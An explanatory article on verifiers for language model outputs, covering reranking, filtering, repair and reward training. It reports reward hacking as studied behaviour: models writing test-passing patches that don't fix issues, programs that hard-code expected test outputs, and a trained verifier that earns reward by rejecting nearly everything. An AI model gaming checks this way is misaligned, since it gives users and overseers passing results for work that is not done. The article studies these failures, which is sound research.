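# Learned verifiers for language model outputs: reranking, filtering, repair and reward, and the risk of exploiting the check

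## What a verifier is and how its verdict is used

A verifier is a program or model that takes a task and a proposed answer and returns a verdict, such as pass or fail, or a numerical score. Developers of large language models use verifiers to discard bad answers, choose among the rest, show a model what it got wrong, and supply the reward when they train a model by trial and error. Some verifiers are a few lines of handwritten code. To make a learned verifier, someone collects outputs and labels them good or bad, then either trains a neural network on the labels or has a computer search for a program that agrees with them.

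A language model can give a verifier different answers to choose among because its output is partly random. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and the software draws one, until it draws a special token that ends the answer. *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying model outputs, describes this process formally in its background section. Running the same coding prompt a hundred times may produce a hundred different programs, only some of which work.

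### The objective and its stand-in

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, write a verifier as a function v(x, y, z), where x is the task, y is the model's output, and z is any values the check needs to extract from y. The function returns 1 if the output has some property and 0 if it doesn't. The target objective is what the designer ultimately wants from the output, such as a correct proof or working code. Verifiers seldom test this directly, and most test a proxy, a measurable property that usually accompanies the objective.

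HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, has a task that shows the difference. The model must write a function that converts a number to another base and returns the digits as a string. The target objective is a function that is right for every number a user might pass to it. The proxy is a handful of unit tests, each of which calls the function on one input and compares the result with the expected string. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, answered with a program that amounts to this:

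```
def change_base(x, base):
    digits = ""
    while x > 0:
        digits = str(x % base) + digits
        x = x // base
    return digits
```

The loop converts x to another base by taking the remainder as the last digit, dividing, and repeating, so it correctly converts 8 to "22" in base 3. But if x is 0, the loop never starts, and the function returns an empty string instead of "0". None of the HumanEval tests for this function uses zero, so the program passes them all. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, found this case by reading programs that had passed. They found 19 such cases among six models' answers.

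That count was probably low for its time. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests and reran 26 models. The largest drops in pass rate ranged from 19.3 to 28.9 percent, depending on how many attempts each model had. These results come from old models and easy exercises, but the gap between passing the tests and being correct persists on harder tasks.

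The objective is also less obvious on those tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must resolve 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, and tests grade each patch. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three of those projects review 296 AI-written patches. It concluded that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human patches their projects had merged. They rejected some AI-written patches over style and others for failing to fix the issue or breaking other code, so someone who only wants the bug fixed would count fewer failures than a maintainer. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest dates from late 2025, so the study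 is better evidence about the tests than about what current models can do.

### What a verifier compares the output with

The most useful way to classify verifiers is by what they compare an answer with. Gupta and Joshi (2026) group them this way in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. They find that what a verifier checks and who built it predict its mistakes better than the family it belongs to.

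An answer checker extracts the final answer from an output, normalizes its format, and tests whether it equals a reference answer. The simplest checkers require identical text, so they reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2"; better ones parse the mathematics. Unit tests compare a program's behaviour with expected results, but only on the inputs the test writer thought of. A proof checker such as Lean compares every step of a proof with the rules of logic, so it leaves no cases untested. However, it verifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may be a mistranslation of the original problem.

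All of these are executable verifiers, which run as ordinary code. A neural scorer is instead a network trained on many labelled outputs to assign a numerical score to a new one, based on the patterns that separated good outputs from bad in its training data. A process reward model is a neural scorer that grades each step of a solution, as well as or instead of the result. A judge is a language model, with or without special training for judging, that receives the task and the answer and gives a verdict. It compares the answer with whatever its prompt supplies, such as a reference answer or a list of criteria, and otherwise with what it learned in training.

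One project often needs several kinds of verifier. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses exact text matching for one set of questions, a mathematical equivalence checker for arithmetic and algebra, and test cases for code. For trivia, science and medical questions, it uses a small Llama model as a judge. The judge is given the question, the reference answer and the answer being checked, and replies yes or no.

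Learned programs are a newer hybrid of unit tests and neural scorers. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka start with labelled outputs, have a language model write small Python checks, and search for a set of one to six checks whose combined verdict best matches the labels. The selected checks run as code, like a unit test, but their standard for judging outputs comes from labelled examples, like a neural scorer's.

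### Two ways to be wrong

A false positive is a bad output that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a good output that it rejects. *Veritas* (2026), a system in which a language model writes verifiers for agent tasks, instructs that model to guard against both. The verifier must reject an answer that only fakes the job and accept a correct answer in unexpected wording. These requirements conflict, because loosening a check to accept more good outputs also lets in more bad ones.

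The numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose a model writes 100 programs for the base-conversion task and an expert determines that 60 are right.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program is right | 57 | 3 (false negatives) | 60 |
| Program is wrong | 10 (false positives) | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 67 | 33 | 100 |

Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, 57 of 67, or 85%. Recall is the share of correct programs that the verifier accepts, 57 of 60, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of incorrect programs that it accepts, 10 of 40, or 25%. The false negative rate is the share of correct programs that it rejects, 3 of 60, or 5%.

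Precision depends on the model as well as the verifier. If the same verifier, with the same error rates, checks programs for a harder task on which only 20 in 100 are right, it accepts 19 right programs and 20 wrong ones, and its precision drops from 85% to 49%. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models write executable verifiers, avoids this problem by measuring the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, neither of which depends on the proportion of answers that are right.

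Verifiers differ in the kinds of errors they make. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based answer checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Test suites can also make both kinds of error. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, were broken. In some tasks the tests required implementation details that the prompt never mentioned, and in others they covered so little that incomplete fixes passed.

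### One task, four uses

How much an error matters depends on what happens to the verdict. Take the base-conversion task again, with its incomplete tests as the verifier.

The mildest use of a verdict is to filter outputs. For example, a developer runs each program against the tests and drops the ones that fail. The model wrote the programs before the verdict existed and learns nothing from it, so false positives, meaning incorrect programs that pass the tests, get through about as often as the model happens to produce them. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 873 patches from a coding model's training data, all included because they had passed tests. A language model reviewed the patches and classified 6.9% as wrong fixes. Other model reviews put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%, and no human labelled the cases.

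In reranking, the developer samples N programs, scores each one (for example, by the share of tests passed or with a neural scorer) and keeps the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N, favors high-scoring programs even when their scores are undeserved. If a task is so hard that every sample is wrong, and each wrong program has a 2% chance of passing the tests, a developer who draws one sample gets a false positive 2% of the time. With a hundred independent samples, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real samples from one model share mistakes, which lowers the figure, but more sampling still gives the check more chances to fail. The same is true of a filter that keeps sampling until a program passes.

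In repair, the verdict goes back to the model, usually with a message about what failed, which gives the model information about the check itself. Wang and colleagues' collection includes an attempt at the same task by InCoder, an early code model, that used ordinary division instead of whole-number division and so returned a long string of decimals. A failed test would expose the error, and a one-character change would fix it. The repaired program would pass every test but still return an empty string for zero, because the feedback covers only the inputs in the tests, and zero isn't one of them. A model that can see the expected outputs can also pass the tests by writing those outputs into the program.

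A verdict has the most influence when it is used as a reward, because it then changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model being trained, called the policy, samples several programs for a task. An automatic check gives each program a reward, typically 1 or 0, and an update makes the policy more likely to produce the rewarded programs. This repeats over many tasks and many rounds. Gupta and Joshi point out that the standard training method amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

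False positives differ in how much harm they do as a training signal. The missing zero case is fairly harmless, because a program that handles zero and one that doesn't both receive a reward of 1, so the reward neither discourages nor encourages the bug. The harm is greater on a task where honest attempts nearly always fail and receive 0, while a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected strings receives 1. Each update then favours that program. A false positive is exploitable if the model can learn to produce what triggers it.

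Rajan has direct evidence that more capable models get bad patches past the same tests more often. Two Anthropic models tried to write passing patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the issue. Patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix came from the older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on 22.4% of tasks and from Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%, averaged over three runs. Both had instructions to cheat and access to part of the reference fix, which a policy in training normally lacks, and a patch can differ from the reference without being wrong. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue itself describes, the rates are 8.2% and 21.8%. Either way, the rate more than doubled on the same tests, so it is hard to state a test suite's false positive rate without saying what is trying to get past it.

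### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, a name that comes from monetary policy. *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), by the British economist Charles Goodhart, reprints a paper he wrote for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography lists the original paper as the first reference to the law.

Central banks in the early 1970s could not set inflation directly, so they tried to control it by steering the money supply. Each tended to target the measure of money that had tracked national income, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. As Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018), the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. His law is that a pattern in past data is liable to break down "once pressure is placed upon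 it for control purposes". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

Goodhart meant the remark as a joke, and says it rested on limited observation with no deeper analysis. It does not specify how much pressure a measure can take, and later writers have separated several variants of it. But the mechanism he describes applies well to verifiers. Once the authorities act on a measure, the people it describes have reason to change their behaviour, and the old correlation was observed under their old behaviour. Similarly, a test suite's record of sorting a model's programs well comes from the programs the model ordinarily writes, and training against the suite changes which programs it writes.

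Reward hacking means satisfying the check in a way that does not meet the target objective, whether or not this is intentional. A lookup table of test answers is a clear case, while the forgotten zero is better described as a mistake that the tests missed. The verifier returns 1 for both, so someone has to read the program or run it on inputs that the tests left out to tell them apart.

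## Neural networks trained to judge answers

Neural verifiers differ mainly in where their training labels come from. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) based its labels on final answers, the easiest source to collect. Its GPT-3 models are long obsolete, but later work still builds on the method.

### Labels from final answers

The team collected GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems with worked solutions. They trained one model, the generator, for only two passes over the 7,500 training problems, because more training made its solutions too similar. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each of these problems, roughly 750,000 in all. They labeled a solution 1 if its final number matched the reference answer and 0 if it didn't, so nobody had to read the reasoning. They then trained a second model, for a single pass, to predict the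 label from the problem and the solution.

This second model, the verifier, is a language model that uses its score for one reserved token to estimate the chance that the solution is right. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and the label. An estimate of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 if the label is 1 and 0.81 if the label is 0. If 70% of the solutions with some pattern have the label 1, an estimate of 0.7 gives the lowest average squared error. People therefore read these scores as probabilities, but this is only safe for solutions like the ones in the training data.

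Cobbe and colleagues had the verifier judge a solution after every token. It learned more slowly than a verifier that judged only finished solutions, but became more accurate. They suspect that judging at every token leads the network to assess the reasoning throughout, whereas a verifier that judges only whole solutions tends to memorise the right answers.

A solution can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. In one GSM8K problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally, so each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6. A solution that added 4 and 2 to get 6 would still get the label 1, and training would raise the verifier's score for similar reasoning.

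Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had people check the reasoning behind right answers on GSM8K. For a model that was trained on the worked solutions and chose its answers by majority vote, 11.4% of right answers came with at least one wrong step. For a model trained instead on its own solutions that reached the right answer, the figure was 19.8%, though the annotators disagreed so much that anything from 8% to 32% is defensible.

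The damage to the verifier was smaller than these figures suggest. When Uesato and colleagues trained a verifier on final-answer labels, its scores agreed better with human judgments of the steps than with the labels it had trained on. A plausible explanation is that sound solutions resemble one another, while solutions that reach the right answer by luck go wrong in many ways, so the network mostly learns the patterns of sound reasoning. In an example from Cobbe and colleagues, the verifier gave a low score to a solution with a faulty explanation and a right answer, which counts as an error because the label marks the solution correct.

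Uesato and colleagues caution that this may not carry over to other tasks. GSM8K answers are whole numbers, which are hard to guess correctly by chance. On a yes-or-no question, about half of blind guesses would get the label 1.

### Labels for each step

A process reward model needs a label for every step. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to find the first step with a major mistake, meaning one that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo before reaching the right answer. Steps before the mistake count as correct, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect. In the Beth example, the solver who got the right answer by luck would be marked incorrect from the first line. Each label records whether the solution is sound so far, so the score after the last step covers all the reasoning.

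These labels are expensive. The team dropped about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed or a problem was ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Although they collected labels only for problems where the model's majority answer was wrong, they still had too little data to train a verifier from scratch, so they started from the one they had trained on final answers. The step labels made little difference. When each verifier picked among sampled solutions, 3.5% of the right answers had faulty reasoning with step labels and 4.4% with final-answer labels, a difference well within the annotators' disagreement.

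Stronger evidence for step labels came from harder problems. *PRO-Step* (2026), a paper on training models that look up documents as they reason, credits Lightman and colleagues with first showing that verifying individual steps improves mathematical reasoning. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. That is about eighty times as many labels as Uesato's team had. On MATH problems, a verifier trained on step labels clearly beat one trained on final answers. The difficulty of the problems and the number of labels both changed between the two studies, so either could explain the different result.

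Few groups can pay for 800,000 human judgments, and two of the methods that *PRO-Step* lists, Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, replace the annotators with sampling. The model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how often these attempts reach the right answer. If six of eight succeed, the step might get 0.75. The labels therefore depend on the final answer again, so a wrong step that the model usually corrects later gets a good label, and a sound step just before several difficult ones gets a bad label.

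Where a formal check exists, formal verification tools can supply the labels instead of human annotators. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes recent step verifiers trained this way. It also notes that for agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so developers have to estimate the action's value from the outcome of the task.

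Process reward models have spread to science, medicine and, with *BioPRM* (2026), laboratory protocols. However, according to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), Zheng and colleagues found that existing process reward models typically failed to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. These models also did worse than language models simply prompted to criticise each step.

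### Verifiers that write out a check

The verifiers described so far are classifiers, which read a solution once and output numbers, so they cannot redo a calculation. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained language models to judge in words. In the simplest version, the model reads the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and is trained to answer "Yes" for right solutions and "No" for wrong ones. The score is the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the next token.

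That change alone did about as well as a classifier, or slightly better. The larger gain came from training the model to write a step-by-step check first. The score is then

r = p(Yes | x, y, c),

where x is the problem, y the solution and c the check the model has just written. Any one check may contain a slip, so the team sampled 32 and averaged the 32 probabilities.

In one of the paper's examples, Tim cancels a $60 cable package. He pays $10 for Netflix and gets 20% off Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each. The solution being judged took $10 as the price of both together, discounted it to $8 and concluded that Tim saves $42. A classifier scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier's written check calculated $20 less 20%, or $16, and its average score was 0.0015. This example was chosen to illustrate the point, and not all of the paper's examples are as clear. On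 a harder algebra problem, the classifier gave a wrong solution 0.83 and the generative verifier gave it 0.44, which is better but not a firm rejection.

A generative verifier of this kind needs written checks to learn from as well as labels. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro, an older Google model, write the checks and kept those whose verdict matched the label. At first, many of the checks they kept were poor, because a random guess at the verdict is right half the time. The checks improved when the researchers also gave Gemini another solution with the right final answer. They left that solution out of the verifier's training data, so the verifier had to learn to find errors without one.

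This procedure doesn't remove the problem of lucky answers. A check that correctly marked adding 4 and 2 in Beth's problem as an error would end in "No", contradict the label and be discarded. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) trains a generative verifier on verdicts alone, without written checks, and uses the verifier's confidence as the reward.

The classifier takes much less compute to run because it reads the solution once, while the generative verifier may write a page of text 32 times. The difference matters to a developer who trains a policy on millions of samples. The extra compute improves accuracy and produces an objection that a person can read and dispute. Classifiers can be partly inspected too. Cobbe and colleagues coloured each token by its score, which shows where the verifier's confidence fell but not why. A written check also may not be the real basis for the verdict.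 Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, cite several studies that found no causal link between a model's written reasoning and its final answer, although the problem seems less common in models trained to reason at length.

### Running the program first

A verifier for code can also use the result of running the program. *LEVER* (Ni, Iyer and colleagues, 2023) trained verifiers to read the task, the program and its result, which might be a table from a database, a Python value with its type, or an error message. It labelled each training program by comparing its result with the known correct one. The correct result is not known when the verifier is in use, but the program's result can still reveal a mistake.

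In the LEVER paper's example, the question is how many students in a class are between 20 and 30 years old. The generator writes several database queries, and LEVER multiplies the generator's probability for each one by the verifier's.

| Result of running the query | Generator's probability | Verifier's probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of names | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
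| 5 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Error: no such column | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

LEVER then adds up the products of queries that return the same result, so "5" gets the highest total, 0.35, and is selected. The query the generator ranked highest is rejected because it returns a list of names, which can't answer a "how many" question. This mismatch is easy to detect, and Ni and colleagues used verifiers about 0.5% of the generator's size.

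Removing the programs' results from the verifier's input lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on questions about tables and 5.6 on basic Python exercises, where programs crashed more often, but by only 3.0 on database queries and 1.2 on GSM8K. The method is weakest when a wrong result looks like a right one, such as when a query returns 6 instead of 5. The method also requires an input to run the program on and some assurance that model-written code is safe to run.

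Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, dispense with running the code at judging time. Their verifier reads the full record of a coding agent's work on a software issue and answers YES or NO. The score is the share of probability that goes to YES:

r = p(YES) / (p(YES) + p(NO)).

The training labels still came from tests, so the verifier learned to predict whether a patch would pass them. A bad patch that passed the tests was labeled YES in the training data.

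Verifiers need a lot of training data. Those trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes chose worse answers as the number of candidates grew, and having more candidates reliably helped only above about 20,000 examples. With just 500 examples, their scores differed from the actual success rate by 48 percentage points on average, seven times the error with 100,000.

### Verifiers trained by reinforcement learning

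Zhang's verifiers learned to imitate checks written by another model. Newer code verifiers write their own checks, and reinforcement learning trains them as the policy, rewarding checks that end in a correct verdict.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues gave their verifiers two to five programs for the same contest problem, exactly one of which passed every test. The verifier wrote out its reasoning, without running any code, and chose one program. In training, it earned 1 for the right choice, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. After training, a model with 14 billion parameters chose correctly 80.5% of the time on average across four test sets, compared with 32% for random guessing. When the wrong programs passed 70 to 90% of the tests, it chose correctly 67% of the time.

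Long reasoning accounted for much of this at the larger sizes. A 14-billion-parameter verifier that wrote only short explanations averaged 54%. The team also tried a cheaper method, training the verifier on a fixed set of good and bad responses instead of new ones it generated as it improved. At 14 billion parameters, this lowered the score by 6.7 points and cut the cost of a training step from $37 to $7. At 1.5 billion parameters, the verifier did worse than guessing, largely because it often failed to give a readable answer. Most of the experiments used one model family and none was repeated with different random seeds, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

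Rewarding a verifier for its verdicts creates a new proxy that the verifier can exploit. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening during the development of ARBITER, a 35-billion-parameter verifier that can write and run its own tests before deciding. Since 85% of the programs in its training set were faulty, the verifier could get a high reward by rejecting nearly everything. In a trial run that rewarded only the verdict, the reward rose while accuracy on separate problems stayed between 56% and 58%. Tool calls fell from about five per program to fewer than one.

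Deng and colleagues moved most of the reward for rejecting a faulty program to evidence of the fault. The rejection itself earns 0.05 out of 1. The verifier must also submit code that generates a test input. It gets another 0.05 if that code runs, 0.10 if the input is legal under the problem's rules, 0.75 if the program fails on it, and 0.05 for naming the type of failure. The verifier can't supply equivalent evidence that a program is correct, because a failed search for bugs doesn't prove that there are none. Accepting a correct program therefore earns the full 1, which the verifier can still get by guessing.

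With this reward, ARBITER's accuracy in judging 900 programs for problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad contests rose from 71.4% to 87.4%. Two thirds of the programs were faulty, so rejecting them all would have scored 67%, only about four points below the starting accuracy. Over a larger collection that included these programs, the share of faulty programs for which ARBITER found a failing input rose from 40.6% to 62.7%. Claude Opus 4.8, with no special training and no tools, found one for 75.7%, though its verdicts on the contest programs were about as accurate as ARBITER's. By contrast, in Zhang's 2024 experiments, small trained verifiers had beaten a larger model that was only prompted to judge.

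The team also tried subtracting 0.5 whenever the verifier accepted a faulty program. On the harder contest problems, precision rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, but recall fell from 76.7% to 62.9%. They left the penalty out of the final version because a verifier that rejects correct programs is also poor at choosing among candidates.

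## Small programs learned as verifiers

AutoPyVerifier (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, April 2026) produces a verifier as a short Python file that a person can inspect and edit. A neural verifier is harder to read or correct because it stores what it has learned in its weights. AutoPyVerifier searches for a good verifier by having a language model repeatedly rewrite the most promising sets of checks.

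### From labelled answers to a file of checks

The search starts from a development set, which lists tasks, one model's answer to each, and a label of 1 or 0 for each answer. In the sample data for their software, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka use the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0. The answer "x=2 or x=3" is labeled 1, and "The roots are 1 and 6" is labeled 0.

In the experiments, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote the answers, and each benchmark's own grader labelled them. There were 60 competition problems from AIME, a mathematics exam, and 182 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. There were also 240 tasks from ComplexFuncBench that require a series of function calls, such as arranging travel, and 300 prompts from IFBench with precise instructions, such as ending every sentence with an emoji.

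Each candidate file has three parts. A header lists the checks and the fields each one needs, such as the answer's final number. The second part contains one Python function per check, which returns True or False. The third is a function, `aggregate`, that combines these results into a verdict. By default it accepts an answer only if every check returns True, but the model may write a different rule. Under the prompt's rules, the checks may not use the network, read files or execute code, and the model may not hard-code labels from the development set.

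### Choosing which set to edit

The model first writes up to three files. Each is a node in a graph, and every edited version becomes a new node linked to its parent. At each step, the program picks the node with the highest acquisition value:

acq(n) = F1(n) + α · √(log(1 + T) / (1 + t(n))) − β · |V(n)| + γ · Feas(n)

F1(n) measures how well the set's verdicts match the labels. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so a set scores well only if both are high.

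The square root is an exploration bonus. T is the number of times the program has selected any node, and t(n) is the number of times it has selected this one, so the bonus shrinks for a node that has already had many edits. |V(n)| is the number of check functions, and subtracting it favours small sets. Feas(n) is 1 if the set correctly judges more than half of the good answers and more than half of the bad ones, and 0 otherwise, so a set that accepts or rejects nearly everything gets no credit from this term. The weights α, β and γ set how much each term counts.

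Suppose the program has made ten selections. Set A has an F1 of 0.70 and the program has edited it four times, while set B has an F1 of 0.60 and no edits. Both have two functions and pass the feasibility test, and β and γ are 0.1. With natural logarithms, the square root is 0.69 for A and 1.55 for B. If α is 0.5, A's total is 0.95 and B's is 1.27, so the program selects B. If α is 0.1, the totals are 0.67 and 0.65, so it selects A.

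The search uses the formula only to decide what to edit next. When the search ends, the program returns the set with the highest F1, using size to choose between sets with similar scores.

### How an edit works

Once the program has picked a set, it draws ten random false positives and ten random false negatives from that set's errors and makes two calls to the language model. In the first, the model acts as a critic. It receives the code and the errors, and describes the loopholes that let bad answers pass, the rules that reject good answers, and any redundant or missing checks. In the second, the model acts as a modifier. It receives the critique with the same code and errors, and writes up to three revised files. The program scores these on the development set and adds them to the graph. One search makes 20 such expansions.

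An invented example shows what an edit can do. The task is "Describe Lisbon in exactly two sentences and use the word 'port' twice", and the current set has two checks:

```
def uses_port_twice(x, y, context=None):
    return y.count("port") == 2

def has_two_sentences(x, y, context=None):
    return y.count(".") == 2
```

One answer in the development set reads "Lisbon is an important port. Its ferries cross the Tagus." It uses the word only once, so its label is 0. But "important" contains the letters "port", so the first check counts two and the set accepts the answer. Another answer reads "Lisbon has a busy port. Port wine is sold on the quay." Its label is 1, but the check misses the capitalised "Port" and rejects it. The critic points out that the check counts strings of letters instead of words and is sensitive to capitals. The modifier rewrites it:

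```
def uses_port_twice(x, y, context=None):
    return len(re.findall(r"\bport\b", y.lower())) == 2
```

The `\b` marks match only at the edge of a word, so the first answer now fails and the second passes. The other check still counts every full stop, including the one in "3.5 million". The search gets no signal to correct this until it causes the check to misjudge an answer in the development set.

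### What the scores measure

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka ran the search on all four benchmarks, with each of five language models writing the checks. The table gives the F1 of the best set for each benchmark, multiplied by 100. To test transfer, they applied the same sets, without further search, to answers from a second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

| Benchmark | Writer of the checks | GPT-4.1's answers: before search | After search | Second model's answers: before search | After search |
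|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | GPT-5.4 | 38.8 | 80.1 | 50.1 | 74.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5.4 | 47.4 | 79.6 | 43.9 | 78.7 |
| ComplexFuncBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6 | 96.4 | 23.7 | 74.3 |
| IFBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.4 | 81.5 | 25.1 | 79.5 |

Search raised the score on GPT-4.1's answers in 19 of the 20 combinations of writer and benchmark, by 10.6 to 55.0 points. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5 on LiveCodeBench, where the score stayed at 37.8. Every final set had one to six functions.

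The scores on GPT-4.1's answers come from the same data that guided the search, and Pezeshkpour and Hruschka describe no held-out split. They ran each search with 27 combinations of the three weights and reported the best one. Together, the searches could score up to about 1,700 sets against the same 60 AIME answers, and the best of that many would look better than it is even if the checks had no general value. The scores therefore show how closely a small program can be fitted to known labels, but not how well it would judge new answers.

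The starting scores are also lower than they may seem. GPT-4.1 got 22 of the 60 AIME problems right. A set that rejected all 60 answers would have an F1 of 0.776 at identifying wrong answers and 0 at identifying right ones. The average is 0.388, which matches the starting score of three of the five writers. This averaging method isn't stated in the paper, but it also gives the reported starting scores of 27.7 on ComplexFuncBench and 39.5 on IFBench. On IFBench, GPT-5.4 mini improved from 25.7 to 39.5. A set would score 25.7 by accepting everything and 39.5 by rejecting everything, so this 13.8-point gain may involve no ability to tell good answers from bad.

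Transfer is a better test because the answers are new, but the questions are the same, so a check that had picked up a peculiarity of a particular question would still work. The final sets beat the initial ones in 16 of 20 cases. Claude Haiku 4.5's set showed no change on LiveCodeBench or ComplexFuncBench, and neither did GPT-5.4's on ComplexFuncBench. GPT-5.4 mini's set lost 3.6 points on ComplexFuncBench.

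The ComplexFuncBench failures are hard to interpret. GPT-5.4's set of checks scored 85.1 on GPT-4.1's answers but only 49.7 on the second model's. A set that rejected every answer would also score 49.7 if only about 3 of the 240 were right. With so few right answers, the result is weak evidence about whether the checks can recognise one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 74.3 on the same answers is just as uncertain. The LiveCodeBench and IFBench scores in the table, which dropped by no more than two points, are the strongest evidence that the checks detect more than patterns specific to GPT-4.1's answers.

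### What the selected checks read

The checks are deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same verdict. But some of those inputs come from an extractor model, a language model that reads the task and the answer before the checks run and fills in the fields that the header specifies. An extraction error can therefore change the verdict even if the Python is correct.

The best AIME set depends heavily on this step. Its first check compares the final answer with a field called `reference_answer`. The set that the search started from also made this comparison, but its combining rule ignored the result. The selected set requires a match. The paper doesn't explain where the reference comes from. If it comes from the benchmark, the set is an ordinary answer checker and can't help with a problem whose answer is unknown. If the extractor supplies it, a language model has solved the problem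 and the Python only compares two numbers. A checker with the true answers should score close to 100 on AIME, where every answer is a whole number. The score of 80.1 therefore weakly suggests that the extractor supplies the reference, although the set's other checks could also have rejected right answers.

The LiveCodeBench set has a similar weakness. One check uses the number of sample tests the program passed, but the checks can't run programs, so if the extractor fills in that number, it is a prediction. Another check looks for words such as "probably" and "maybe" in the code. These words may well have accompanied GPT-4.1's failed attempts, but they don't affect whether a program works.

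The best IFBench set works mostly on the text itself, so it comes closer to a true deterministic verifier. It also shows that the number of functions is a poor measure of simplicity, since the penalty in the formula counts the set as one function even though that function contains 32 numbered checks.

One of the 32 checks applies when the prompt asks for bullet points with sub-bullets. It rejects any answer that puts bold text at the start of a bullet, although the instruction doesn't rule out bold text. According to a comment in the code, this is because the parser of IFEval, an older instruction-following benchmark, fails such answers. The search rewards agreement with the labels, so a check that copies a grader's quirk can score as well as one that tests what the user asked for.

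### Using the checks as tools

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest using the sets to rerank or filter answers, guide repair, or supply a reward in training. They tested only one use, giving GPT-4.1 the best set for each benchmark as tools and telling it to call at least one tool on its draft before answering.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 alone | With the checks as tools | Additional right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
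| AIME | 36.7% | 43.3% | 4 of 60 |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.0% | 42.9% | 7 of 182 |
| ComplexFuncBench | 61.7% | 63.3% | 4 of 240 |
| IFBench | 34.7% | 51.7% | 51 of 300 |

Only the gain on IFBench is clearly too large to be chance. IFBench is also the benchmark where a failed check is easiest to act on, since a model told that its answer has too many words can cut some. ComplexFuncBench had the most accurate checks and the smallest gain, so a verifier that predicts failure well may still do little to help the model avoid it.

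The comparison has two weaknesses. GPT-4.1 alone was not told to write a draft and reconsider it, so some of the improvement may come from reconsidering rather than from the checks. The comparison also again used the questions from the search, and the IFBench checks had been fitted to that benchmark's grader on the same prompts.

### Learned programs on new data

Later work on model-written programs has tested them on held-out data. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write three programs per query to grade search results. For the query "when was the salvation army founded", a program looks for the organisation's name, a phrase about its founding and the right year. The final grade is the average of the three programs' grades, rounded down. The team chose its prompts using two collections of queries, made some changes after a pilot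 on a third, and then ran the method once on each test collection.

They measured agreement with human assessors by Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On a 2022 collection of short passages, the programs scored 0.549 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, judging the passages itself, scored 0.542. On scientific articles about COVID-19, the programs scored 0.508 and Sonnet scored 0.679. Adding 16 labelled passages per query to the prompt raised the programs' scores to 0.702 on the short passages and 0.626 on the COVID-19 articles. So labelled examples can help a model write checks that work on new material.

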